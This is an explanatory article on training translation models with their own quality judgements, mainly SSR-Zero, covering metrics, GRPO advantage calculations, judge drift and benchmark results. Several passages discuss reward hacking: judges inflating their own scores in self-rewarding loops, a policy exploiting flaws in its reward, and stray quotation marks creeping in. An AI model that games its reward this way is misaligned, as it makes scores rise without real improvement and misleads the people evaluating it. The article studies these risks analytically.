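# Training machine translation models on their own judgements: self-rewarding reinforcement learning without reference translations, and its risks

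## Machine translation, its quality measures and the idea of self-given reward

Machine translation is the use of computers to translate text from one language into another. The strongest systems today are large language models, which learn much of their ability to translate from ordinary text in many languages. Developers then improve them with further training, which usually requires human translations to imitate or human ratings of quality. Self-rewarding training tries to do without both. The model translates a sentence several times and scores its own attempts, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In *SSR-Zero*, the clearest case, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model this way on 13,130 English and Chinese sentences, with no human translations.

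### References and their faults

The usual standard for judging a machine translation is a reference, a human translation of the same text. This is a weaker standard than the answer to an arithmetic problem, because a sentence can have several good translations. A competent translator might render the Chinese sentence 春天来了 as "Spring has come", "Spring has arrived" or "Spring is here", but a reference records only one of these choices. A machine translation can differ from the reference in every word and still be as good or better.

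References are also expensive, since somebody fluent in both languages has to write each one. Developers who need millions of them collect existing pairs of texts instead, which lowers the quality. Yang and colleagues list the usual problems: the two texts in a pair often differ in meaning, some of the supposedly human text is machine output, and translated text carries traces of the source language that native writing lacks (translationese).

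Even reference translations that professionals make for testing contain errors. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly comparison of systems in which annotators mark the errors in each output, and it often includes the human reference as another entry. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examines these annotations for 2022 to 2024. In the first two years, the reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. The exception was Chinese to English in 2023, where it ranked 12th out of 16. In 2024 it ranked first in none of the three pairs. Depending on the pair, between 19% and 87% of reference segments had at least one marked error. Bulk training data is unlikely to be cleaner, since it is prepared with less care than these test references.

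### Measures of translation quality

Researchers check every other quality measure against human judgement. In direct assessment, bilingual annotators read the source and the translation and give a score from 0 to 100. Some annotators are stricter than others, so researchers usually convert each person's scores into distances from that person's own average. The WMT campaigns in *REBEAL* use a more laborious method called MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which annotators mark individual errors and grade their severity. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last Translation Benchmark* that human scores are noisy and costly, and that scores from two campaigns do not share a scale, so the old models have to be rated again with each new one. Human scoring would be prohibitively expensive for training, which needs far more scores. SSR-Zero scored 16 translations of every sentence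 on each of four passes through the data, or about 840,000 in total.

The oldest automatic measures score how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation. BLEU counts the short sequences of words that the two share. chrF counts shared sequences of characters, so a word with the right stem but the wrong ending still gets partial credit, and chrF++ adds words and word pairs. These scores take little compute and are easy to inspect, but they give good paraphrases lower scores, which matters more as translations improve.

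Trained metrics are neural networks that researchers fit to human quality ratings. COMET takes the source, the translation and a reference, and returns a score. XCOMET, a larger successor, also marks where the errors are. COMETKiwi uses only the source and the translation, a task known as quality estimation (QE). Google's MetricX has a reference version and a QE version. All of these metrics can give a high score to a good translation whose wording differs from the reference, but they can miss differences that matter. Kim and colleagues replaced the names in a reference with other names and left the machine translation unchanged. XCOMET's score for the translation rose in 27% of cases, and MetricX's in 23%.

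The newest approach is to have a language model score the translation. Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, wrote a short prompt, GEMBA-DA, for scoring translations from 0 ("no meaning preserved") to 100 ("perfect meaning and grammar"), with or without a reference. They tested it on 54 sets of translations from WMT 2022, covering English to German, English to Russian and Chinese to English. For every pair of systems, they checked whether the metric and the human raters ranked the same one higher.

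| Measure | What it reads besides the translation | Agreement with humans on the better system |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | reference | 70.8% |
| chrF | reference | 73.4% |
| COMETKiwi | source | 78.8% |
| COMET-22 | source and reference | 83.9% |
| MetricX XXL | reference | 85.0% |
| GEMBA-DA with GPT-4 | source | 87.6% |
| GEMBA-DA with GPT-4 | source and reference | 89.8% |

A general language model without a reference translation thus beat every specialised metric, including those that used one. Model size mattered greatly. GPT-3.5 and its successors gave useful scores, while two smaller GPT-3 models did little better than guessing and GPT-2 produced no usable answers.

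The figures in the table are for whole systems, averaged over many sentences. Training needs a score that separates two translations of the same sentence, which is harder, and the prompted models did less well at it. Kocmi and Federmann measured agreement on single segments with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Without a reference, GPT-4 reached 0.31 to 0.41, slightly better than COMETKiwi. A GPT-3.5 model reached only 0.18 to 0.29, worse than COMETKiwi, although it had comfortably beaten COMETKiwi on whole systems. Coarse scoring is probably part of the reason. About 60% of GPT-4's scores without a reference were exactly 95, and a model can't learn which of two translations is better when both get the same score.

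### Reinforcement learning and the sources of reward

The ordinary way to train a translation model is imitation. The algorithm shows it a source sentence *x* and a reference *y*, and adjusts its weights so that *y* becomes more probable. Reinforcement learning replaces the example with a score. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, set out how the terms apply. The policy is the model itself, regarded as a set of probabilities for the next word given the source and the words so far. Each choice of a word is an action. When the sentence is complete, the policy receives a reward, a single number for the whole translation. Training aims to maximise the average reward over the translations that the policy π would produce:

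$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x, \hat{y})\right]$$

The algorithm cannot compute this average exactly because there are too many possible sentences. Instead, it samples a translation ŷ, obtains its reward, and updates the weights to make ŷ more probable, in proportion to the reward. Many versions first subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward, so that a translation worse than average becomes less probable. GRPO, the algorithm behind SSR-Zero, calculates its baseline from the rewards of a group of translations of the same sentence.

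The formula requires only that *R* return a number, so *R* need not use a reference translation. Anything the training teaches about good translation must come from *R*. For translation, *R* can come from four sources.

The reward can be computed from a reference translation, for instance as the BLEU score between it and the new translation, but this requires a human translation of every training sentence. A trained metric in QE mode needs no reference, but it is trained on many thousands of human ratings of translations and is limited to what those ratings cover. A separate language model can also be prompted to score translations as an external judge. Yang and colleagues cite work on literary translation in which a large model graded both the translation model's reasoning and its result. Finally, the model being trained can be prompted to score the translation it has just written.

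These sources of reward can be combined. COMET already combines two, since it is a trained metric that also uses a reference translation. Surveys of reward design outside translation use slightly different categories. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) divides rewards into rule-based, model-based and self-given. BLEU would be rule-based, while trained metrics and external judges would both be model-based. All these rewards only approximate quality and are open to reward hacking, where the score rises but the translations do not improve. Self-reward is the only type in which no outside party checks the score.

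### Earlier attempts at self-supervision

Wu and colleagues came close to the idea of self-given reward in 2018. They had a Chinese–English model already trained on about 24 million sentence pairs, and four million more Chinese sentences without translations. They translated each of these sentences with beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial translations at each step, and used the model's output as the reference. They then sampled other translations from the same model and rewarded them by their BLEU score against that reference.

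Reinforcement learning with pseudo-references worked about as well as with human references. The starting model scored 24.29 BLEU on the test set, which rose to 25.22 with pseudo-references and 25.04 with human ones. But plain imitation, on the original pairs plus the pseudo-references, gave 25.31, so it is hard to credit the reward with much of the gain. The reward also limits how far the model can improve, because it measures resemblance to the model's first answer and not quality. A translation better than that answer would receive a lower reward than a copy of it.

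In January 2024, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) brought the model's own judgement into the training of general assistants. The paper argued that a fixed reward model, fitted to human preferences, limits any model trained on it, and that a model which scores its own answers could improve at judging and writing together. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. In each round, the model wrote four answers to a prompt, graded each out of 5 three times and averaged the grades. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then trained it to favour the best answer over the worst.

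The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4% over three versions. Its agreement with human rankings of answers also rose, from 78.7% to 81.7%. The gain in agreement is more interesting for self-reward, but it is modest. Agreement was 65.1% before any training on judging examples, so the human-ranked examples added over 13 points and the self-rewarding rounds added three. The answers also more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues concede that this may explain some of the apparent gain in win rate, since judges tend to favour long answers.

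In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up that July, researchers from Meta, Berkeley and New York University tried to train the judge as well. They gave one model three roles: actor, judge, and a "meta-judge" that compares two of the judge's verdicts and picks the more accurate. The length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for self-rewarding without the meta-judge. However, after two rounds, the judge's average score for answers from the same unchanged model had risen from an earlier 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The meta-judge picked the verdict with the higher score in 98% of comparisons, up from 63% a round earlier.

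In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed in mathematics that reinforcement learning could start directly from a base model, one with no training on worked examples or instructions. Simple rules set its reward by checking whether the final answer was right and the response had the proper format. Because a translation has no single right answer to check, *MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), published that April, kept the format rule but replaced the answer check with a quality measure. A badly formatted response got a fixed penalty, while a well-formatted one got 1 point plus its translation's score, which was BLEU, COMETKiwi or the sum of the two.

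The measure used as the reward determined what the model learned. Before training, Feng and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter model scored 31.1 on BLEU and 63.4 on COMETKiwi from English to Chinese. Training on BLEU raised BLEU to 40.1 but COMETKiwi only to 64.6. Training on COMETKiwi raised that score to 72.1, above every commercial model in the comparison, but lowered BLEU to 23.1. Training on the sum of the two raised both, to 41.0 and 69.4. They describe the translations as literal after training on BLEU and freer after training on COMETKiwi. XCOMET, which was not part of any of the three rewards, scored the freer translations higher, but it belongs to the same family of metrics as COMETKiwi and so is not a very independent check.

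The COMETKiwi version had already dropped the reference translations from the reward. The only human supervision left was the ratings used to train COMETKiwi, and a month later SSR-Zero replaced COMETKiwi's score with the model's own.

### Judging and translating

Self-reward might work because, as Kocmi and Federmann remarked, a model able to translate may also be able to tell good translations from bad. Its scores need not be accurate, as long as they rank better attempts above worse ones more often than not. A model's attempts at a translation vary in quality, and if it can identify the good ones, training can make it produce them more consistently. That would make the model more reliable without adding to its knowledge, which fits the results for general assistants. Yuan and colleagues saw gains on most kinds of request but none in mathematics and logical reasoning, and concluded that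 their method mainly helps a model use what it already knows. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports poor results for earlier self-rewarding methods in mathematics.

Zouhar and colleagues argue that judging a translation expertly often takes the same skill as producing it, so a model may miss an error for the same reason it made it. For example, Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech with the feminine word for nurses. A judge that does not infer that the nurses are men will pass the translation, though it can catch the mistake when told to check the gender. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) provides some evidence for this concern from translations of classical Pali texts into English. GEMBA scoring without references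 was the best available way to find serious errors when the judge was a strong model, but it did worse when the judge was about as capable as the translators. In self-rewarding training, the judge is always as capable as the translator because they are the same model.

Whether a model can improve by training on its own judgements therefore depends on the kind of errors it makes. It can learn to avoid clumsy or careless translations, because it would give them low scores. But it gives full marks to errors like the one in the Czech nurses example, so training on those scores would reinforce them.

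## How a model scores and trains on its own translations

SSR-Zero starts from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model that has had no training in following instructions. Yang and colleagues use it both as the actor, which translates, and as the judge, which scores the translations. They apply the same procedure to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B.

### The training loop

Each training step starts with a batch of 128 sentences.

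1. The training program puts each sentence into a translation prompt.
2. The actor writes 16 translations of each sentence. It draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities (a sampling temperature of 1.0), so the attempts differ.
3. The program puts each translation, together with its source sentence, into a judge prompt of its own.
4. The judge answers each prompt with a score from 0 to 100. Its temperature is zero, which means that it always takes the most probable next word, so chance plays no part in the score.
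5. A regular expression, a pattern for matching text, extracts the number from the judge's answer.
6. The GRPO algorithm turns the scores into a small change to the model's weights, and the next step uses the changed model in both roles.

The batch size counts source sentences, not translations, according to verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, a guide to the open-source training software the team used. One step therefore produces 2,048 translations and the same number of judgements, and four passes through the data take about 410 steps.

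The 13,130 training sentences come from 6,565 English–Chinese pairs that Feng and colleagues selected from WMT data for MT-R1-Zero, leaving out sentences shorter than 30 characters. Yang and colleagues split the pairs and used both sentences in each as source sentences. The data therefore contains human translations, but training never shows the model which sentences are paired or uses one as a reference translation for the other.

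### The two prompts

The actor's prompt comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It describes an assistant that reasons about a question and then answers it, with separate tags around the reasoning and the answer. The request is a single line asking for a translation into the target language. Only the text between the answer tags goes into the judge's prompt, so the actor cannot raise its score by arguing for its translation in its reasoning.

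The judge's prompt opens with the same description of an assistant that reasons before answering, followed by the reference-free version of GEMBA-DA's question. Yang and colleagues add a rule that the judge must give zero to any translation that contains irrelevant content (such as comments on the translation), is in the wrong language, or offers several versions.

The added rule blocks some shortcuts to a high score. Offering three versions raises the chance that one of them is right, and copying the source sentence preserves its meaning perfectly. However, the rule is only an instruction to the judge. No separate program identifies the language or counts the versions, so the rule works only when the judge detects the problem and applies the instruction.

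### From scores to rewards

The self-reward is the judge's score for a translation ŷ of the source *x*, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$r_{\text{self}} = \frac{M_{\text{self}}(x, \hat{y})}{100}$$

Here *M*<sub>self</sub> is the model in its current state of training. A second reward, which an ordinary program computes, is 1 if the actor's output has the required tags and 0 if it does not. The total is their sum, except that a badly formatted output always gets nothing:

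$$r_{\text{all}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{self}} + r_{\text{format}} & \text{if } r_{\text{format}} = 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } r_{\text{format}} = 0 \end{cases}$$

A well-formatted output therefore earns between 1 and 2 points. A flawless translation with a missing tag earns 0, while nonsense with the correct tags gets 1 point for its format. This is harsh, but the format check is the only part of the reward that does not depend on the model's own scoring.

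### From rewards to an update

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a DeepSeek paper on mathematical reasoning. PPO, the standard algorithm at the time, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and this network is usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO replaces the network's prediction with the average reward of a group of outputs sampled for the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question, compared with 16 in SSR-Zero.

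For a group of *G* outputs with rewards *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>G</sub>, the advantage of output *i* is its distance from the group's mean, in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Every word of an output gets the same advantage, because the judge scores the translation as a whole. If an otherwise excellent translation has one bad word, its score doesn't show which word that is. The model learns to avoid the word only over many samples, as outputs with it keep scoring below outputs without it.

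Training then changes the weights θ to maximise this objective, where *p* is the translation prompt and *o*<sub>i</sub> is the actor's full output, including its reasoning:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\Big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid p)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_i \mid p)}$$

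The ratio ρ<sub>i</sub> is the output's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it, so it starts at 1. Training makes the output more probable if its advantage is positive, because raising the ratio then raises the objective, and less probable if its advantage is negative.

The clip function limits how far the model is pushed to change an output's probability using one batch. Raising a good output's ratio above 1 + ε brings no further gain, nor does lowering a bad output's ratio below 1 − ε. Yang and colleagues do not give their ε, but verl's default is 0.2, which would remove the incentive once a good output had become 20% more probable. Clipping only matters when the program makes several updates from one batch. With a single update, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the ratio is still 1, so clipping has no effect.

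The last term is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually a frozen copy of the model before training and has nothing to do with reference translations. The KL divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. The DeepSeek team used a β of 0.04. Yang and colleagues set it to zero because they saw better results that way, but this removes the only term that pulls the model back towards its starting point.

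Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* when developers can safely leave out the penalty. A learned reward model is accurate only on outputs similar to its training examples, and the penalty keeps the policy near them. A rule that checks the answer to a mathematics problem works equally well on any output, so the penalty isn't needed for this purpose. SSR-Zero leaves out the penalty, as developers do for mathematics, but its reward is a model's judgement and has the same weakness as a learned reward model.

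SSR-Zero trains without a KL penalty, so its main restraints are a low learning rate and a short run. A penalty would have limited drift in both the actor and the judge, since they share weights, but it would not have made the judge any better. *Controllable AI* (2026) points out that a KL penalty does not repair a reward that is out of date or open to exploitation.

| Setting | SSR-Zero-7B |
|---|---|
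| Training data | 6,565 English and 6,565 Chinese sentences |
| Passes through the data | 4 |
| Sentences per step | 128 |
| Translations per sentence | 16 |
| Temperature | 1.0 for translating, 0 for judging |
| Maximum output length | 1,024 tokens |
| Learning rate | 0.0000005, constant |
| KL coefficient | 0 |
| Entropy coefficient (a bonus for varied output) | 0 |
| Hardware and time | 8 GPUs, about 17 hours |

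### A worked example

Yang and colleagues illustrate the method with three translations of 春天来了. "Spring come." scores 35, "Spring has come." scores 60 and "Spring has arrived." scores 95. If these were the whole group and all three had the right format, their rewards would be 1.35, 1.60 and 1.95, with a mean of 1.633 and a standard deviation of 0.246. The advantage of "Spring come." would be (1.35 − 1.633) / 0.246 = −1.15, and the other two would get −0.14 and 1.29.

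The update makes "Spring has arrived." more probable and "Spring come." less probable. It also makes "Spring has come." slightly less probable, although it is good English. GRPO compares each translation's score with the group's average, so a translation that scores below average becomes less probable even if every translation in the group is excellent.

The table shows what happens to the advantages when the judge's scores change.

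| Change to the scores | "Spring come." | "Spring has come." | "Spring has arrived." | Advantages, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 60 | 95 | −1.15, −0.14, 1.29 |
| All 5 points higher | 40 | 65 | 100 | −1.15, −0.14, 1.29 |
| All 40 points higher, up to the limit of 100 | 75 | 100 | 100 | −1.41, 0.71, 0.71 |
| All equal | 95 | 95 | 95 | 0, 0, 0 |
| One point between best and rest | 95 | 95 | 96 | −0.71, −0.71, 1.41 |
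| Middle translation raised | 35 | 90 | 95 | −1.41, 0.61, 0.80 |
| Worst translation raised | 90 | 60 | 95 | 0.54, −1.40, 0.86 |

### How much normalisation protects against bad scores

Yang and colleagues argue that a model can learn from its own judgements even if it translates poorly and so may judge poorly. They say GRPO makes training depend on relative rankings rather than absolute scores, "which provides robustness to noisy self-judgments". They add that the three-billion-parameter model also improved, although it is a weaker judge.

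The argument holds for errors that affect the whole group alike. Adding 5 points to every score also raises the mean by 5, so the differences stay the same. Halving every difference has no effect either, because the standard deviation halves too. A judge that is too generous, or that uses only the top of the scale, can therefore still give the right update. So can a judge that is more lenient about some source sentences than others, since GRPO only compares translations of the same sentence. Self-preference also cancels out if it adds a fixed bonus to the model's own work, because the model wrote all 16 candidates.

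This protection fails when scores reach the top of the scale. If the judge adds 40 points to every score in the example, two translations hit the limit of 100, so "Spring has come." is reinforced as strongly as "Spring has arrived." If all the scores in a group are equal, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

Equal scores may well be common. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), a different team from SSR-Zero's, measured how often strong language models give a translation the highest possible score. When scoring translations one at a time, as SSR-Zero's judge does, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave top marks to 28–64% of them, depending on the test set, and DeepSeek-R1 to 19–47%. When the models saw all the candidates for a sentence together, these ranges fell to 22–40% and 3–13%. There is no such figure for SSR-Zero's judge, but it is a much smaller model, and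 there is little reason to expect it to make finer distinctions.

The problem can also get worse during training, as the outputs in a group become more similar in quality. In *PAPO* (2026), where the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the share of groups that gave Qwen2.5-7B no signal rose from about 40% to 69%. A scale of 0 to 100 allows more differences between scores, provided the judge uses its range.

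Nearly equal scores cause the opposite problem, because a tiny difference can produce a large advantage. In the example, a translation that scores one point above two tied ones gets an advantage of 1.41, more than the 1.29 that "Spring has arrived." got for a lead of 35 points. In a group of 16, a translation that scores one point above 15 tied ones gets an advantage of 3.87, the highest possible for that group size. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO*. They found it in image generation, where reward models gave similar images nearly identical scores and GRPO magnified the differences. The scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark or oversaturated.

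Liu and colleagues propose leaving out the division by the standard deviation, so that a one-point lead would count for far less than a 35-point lead. But the division also protects GRPO against a judge that gives scores in a narrow range, so removing it would have a drawback for self-reward. Pref-GRPO instead compares the outputs in pairs and uses each one's share of wins as its reward.

Training depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as the ranking. If the judge raises its score for "Spring has come." from 60 to 90, the order of the three translations does not change. But the advantage of that translation rises from −0.14 to 0.61, so training now encourages it instead of discouraging it.

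The most serious errors are those that favour some candidates over others. If the judge misses the grammatical mistake in "Spring come." and gives it 90, its advantage rises from −1.15 to 0.54, and training makes the mistake more common. Normalisation does not correct the error, and it also distorts the advantages of the other candidates. The advantage of "Spring has come." drops to −1.40, although its own score has not changed, because the inflated score raises the average.

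*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, an output's advantage cannot exceed the square root of *G* − 1, however extreme its reward, which is where the 3.87 comes from. This limits the update that a single absurd score can produce. But as that score moves away from the rest, the differences between all the other advantages shrink towards zero, and the model stops learning from the group which of its ordinary outputs are better.

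SSR-Zero limits scores to between 0 and 100, which limits the effect of an extreme judgement, but its format rule can still create outliers. Suppose eight translations score 80 and eight score 90. Their advantages are −1 and 1. If one of the translations scoring 90 lacks a tag, its reward drops from 1.90 to 0 and its advantage becomes −3.85. The other seven at 90 get advantages of 0.38, and the eight at 80 get 0.15. The gap in advantage between better and worse translations shrinks to a ninth of its former size, and training now encourages the worse ones too. This probably matters most early on, before the model has learned the format.

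Whether the judge's errors do lasting harm depends on how often it fails good translations and passes bad ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses GRPO with a grader that passes or fails each answer and is sometimes wrong. The effect of training depends on the value left after subtracting two shares from one: the share of good answers the grader fails and the share of bad answers it passes. A grader that fails 20% of good translations and passes 30% of bad ones has a value of 0.5, so training still improves the model, though more slowly than with a perfect grader. At zero, the grader is no better than chance and the model learns nothing on average, while below zero, training makes the model worse.

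This supports Yang and colleagues on random errors, which have plenty of opportunity to average out over SSR-Zero's roughly 840,000 scores. But if the judge always overlooks a certain kind of mistake, or always prefers a certain style, the errors do not average out, and every update pushes the model in the same direction. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of training with unreliable rewards, likewise concludes that the outcome depends largely on the structure of the errors. It adds that a model can exploit a flaw in its reward only if it sometimes produces outputs that trigger the flaw.

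Evidence suggests that judges make consistent errors on difficult translations. *GRRM* paired expert translations of sentences full of idioms, slang and technical terms with the best of four attempts by a weaker model. Gemini-2.5-Pro ranked the expert's version first in only 51% of cases when it scored the two separately, but in 89% when it saw them together. It could recognise the better translation, but when it judged each one alone it often missed the faults in a plausible one. *GRRM* criticises SSR-Zero for scoring candidates separately.

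The three-billion-parameter model's improvement does not prove that its judgements were informative. The survey describes experiments in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little or got worse, and researchers still disagree about why. Both SSR-Zero models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, so either might have improved without informative judgements. No comparable experiment has settled the question for translation. Yang and colleagues did not train a version on random scores, which would have tested this and shown how much the model gains from the format reward alone.

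### How the judge changes during training

The outputs *o*<sub>i</sub> in the objective come from the actor, not the judge, and GRPO treats the judge's scores as fixed numbers. The update therefore does not directly reward the model for giving high scores. This distinguishes SSR-Zero from training that reinforces the grade itself, where inflating the grade is the easiest way to succeed.

 But the two roles share one set of weights, so every update to the actor also changes the judge.

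SSR-Zero thus has a live judge, which always uses the current weights. Yang and colleagues think this helps, because a model that learns to translate better may also learn to judge better. Other researchers keep the judge frozen. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of chemistry models, does so because a changing judge would keep shifting the target for the model being trained. Freezing the judge also made the results easier to interpret, since any improvement had to come from the model being trained.

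Normalisation removes part of this problem. The same weights score all 16 translations of a sentence, so a judge that gives higher scores for the same quality from one step to the next still compares them on equal terms. The drift does harm if it pushes scores to the limit of 100 or changes which translations the judge prefers. It also makes the average self-reward a poor measure of progress, because a rise could come from better translations or from higher scores for the same quality.

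The prompts are a likely route for such drift. The actor's and judge's prompts open with the same instruction to reason before answering, which Yang and colleagues included in the judge's prompt so that the judge would benefit from reasoning skills acquired in training. But the actor acquired no such skills. Its outputs shrank from about 200 tokens to between 60 and 70, and its reasoning became a stock sentence saying it needed to translate the text. The judge could easily start skipping its reasoning too, although the paper doesn't report the length of the judge's answers.

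The reward also failed to stop SSR-Zero-7B from putting unnecessary quotation marks around its translations late in training, after about 300 steps. The format check covers only the tags, so it could not catch this, and the judge evidently did not deduct enough to prevent it. Yang and colleagues blame the quotation marks for a fall in the model's English-to-Chinese scores after the third pass through the data.

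As a policy changes during training, its outputs become less like those its reward model learned from. *DeepSeekMath* therefore also tested retraining the reward model on fresh outputs, mixed with 10% of older data. The labels for that reward model came from checking whether answers were correct. SSR-Zero's judge changes at every step, but it never receives any new information about which translations are good.

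### SSR-X-Zero: adding an outside score

Yang and colleagues also trained a version with an outside check, SSR-X-Zero, whose reward includes a COMET score between 0 and 1:

$$r_{\text{X}} = r_{\text{format}} \times (1 + r_{\text{COMET}} + r_{\text{self}})$$

As before, a badly formatted output gets nothing.

SSR-X-Zero needs a human translation of every training sentence because COMET uses references. This removes the main attraction of SSR-Zero, but SSR-X-Zero produced the team's best results. Training took 42 hours instead of 17, with a ninth GPU to run COMET.

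COMET can help where the self-reward gives no signal. If the judge awards 95 to all 16 translations, COMET's scores alone determine the advantages. The formula weights the two rewards equally, but GRPO adds them before it normalises, so the reward that varies more within a group has more influence on the update, whether or not it is more accurate. If one candidate leads another by 0.20 on the judge's score and trails by 0.03 on COMET's, it still gets the higher combined reward. COMET can reverse the judge's ranking of two candidates only if its scores differ by more than the judge's do.

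*JudgePanel* (2026) describes a remedy, the GDPO algorithm, which normalises each reward separately and then combines the results with chosen weights. COMET's scores would then always contribute to the combined reward when they differ within a group. However, small and possibly meaningless differences in those scores would also be magnified, as GRPO does with the judge's scores.

SSR-X-Zero did not start adding quotation marks, and its scores kept improving for longer. The reference translations may explain this, because a translation with stray quotation marks around it matches them less closely. COMET's weights also stay fixed during training, so at least one part of the reward does not change with the model.

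## What translation quality the trained models reached

Yang and colleagues tested their models on English-to-Chinese and Chinese-to-English translation with three public test sets: WMT23, WMT24 and FLORES-200, which contains the same sentences in about 200 languages. The training sentences came from the WMT campaigns of 2017 to 2020, so they do not overlap with the two newer WMT sets. The team scored every translation with the largest versions of two trained metrics: COMETKiwi-XXL, which needs no reference translation, and XCOMET-XXL, which uses one. The main score for each direction is the average of both metrics over the three test sets.

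### Scores before and after training

Self-rewarding training raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores from 73.97 to 87.37 for Chinese-to-English translation and from 75.29 to 86.39 for English-to-Chinese. The three-billion-parameter model started much lower and gained more. The "Instruct" models in the table are versions that Qwen's developer, Alibaba, trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
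|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (base) | 54.12 | 43.43 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 83.31 | 76.48 |
| SSR-Zero-3B | about 86 | 81.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 73.97 | 75.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.19 | 81.82 |
| SSR-Zero-7B | 87.37 | 86.39 |
| SSR-X-Zero-7B (with COMET) | 88.00 | 87.19 |
| TowerInstruct-13B | 86.04 | 82.73 |
| GemmaX2-28-9B | 86.92 | 84.57 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 87.51 | 85.95 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 87.96 | 86.74 |
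| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 88.24 | 85.68 |
| GPT-4o | 87.91 | 84.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.89 | 87.04 |

SSR-Zero-7B's gains over the base model, 13.4 points into English and 11.1 into Chinese, overstate the benefit of self-reward. A base model has not learned to answer requests, so it translates badly when asked to. Alibaba's general instruction training produced 84% of the same improvement into English and 59% into Chinese. SSR-Zero-7B's lead over the Instruct model, 2.2 points into English and 4.6 into Chinese, is a better measure of what self-reward adds to ordinary training.

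That lead is still respectable for a model trained for 17 hours on eight GPUs. SSR-Zero-7B beats TowerInstruct-13B and GemmaX2-28-9B, two models built for translation, in both directions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is ten times its size, does better translating into English but worse into Chinese. The newer Qwen3-8B performs about as well as SSR-Zero-7B.

Two rows of the published results look like copying mistakes. All 12 scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro are identical to those of a Qwen2.5-7B that the team trained on COMET's scores, so the table above leaves Gemini out. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct has the same three COMETKiwi scores in both directions, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. This matters because the paper's abstract says SSR-Zero-7B beats this larger model. The XCOMET scores alone still support that claim, with SSR-Zero-7B ahead on all three test sets in both directions.

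Small differences in the table mean little. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) checked how well metrics rank the translations of recent systems. They took 198 English texts from WMT25, drew eight Chinese translations of each at random, and compared the metrics' rankings with human scores. COMETKiwi-XXL had a Kendall's tau of 0.052 and ranked the best of the eight translations first 14.1% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

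This task was harder than the one in the table because many of the translations came from strong systems, and the metric had to rank single texts without the averaging over a whole test set that cancels much of the noise. A 13-point rise from a poor starting point is almost certainly real, but a half-point lead over another good model could arise because the metrics score certain wording higher.

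SSR-X-Zero-7B beat SSR-Zero-7B by 0.6 points into English and 0.8 into Chinese, but this lead deserves particular caution because SSR-X-Zero-7B was trained on COMET, which belongs to the same family as both test metrics. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic rankings may favour systems that pick their output with techniques such as quality estimation, and training on a metric carries a similar risk. SSR-Zero-7B was trained on none of these metrics, so its scores are easier to believe.

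### Ratings by human annotators

For a more direct check, Yang and colleagues had two bilingual annotators rate translations of 200 WMT23 samples in each direction. They compared SSR-Zero-7B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but not with the base model or the larger ones. The z-scores in the table measure ratings in standard deviations from each annotator's average.

| Direction | SSR-Zero-7B, 0 to 100 | Instruct, 0 to 100 | Gap in z-scores |
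|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 85.65 | 82.90 | 0.146 |
| Chinese to English | 91.05 | 89.69 | 0.100 |

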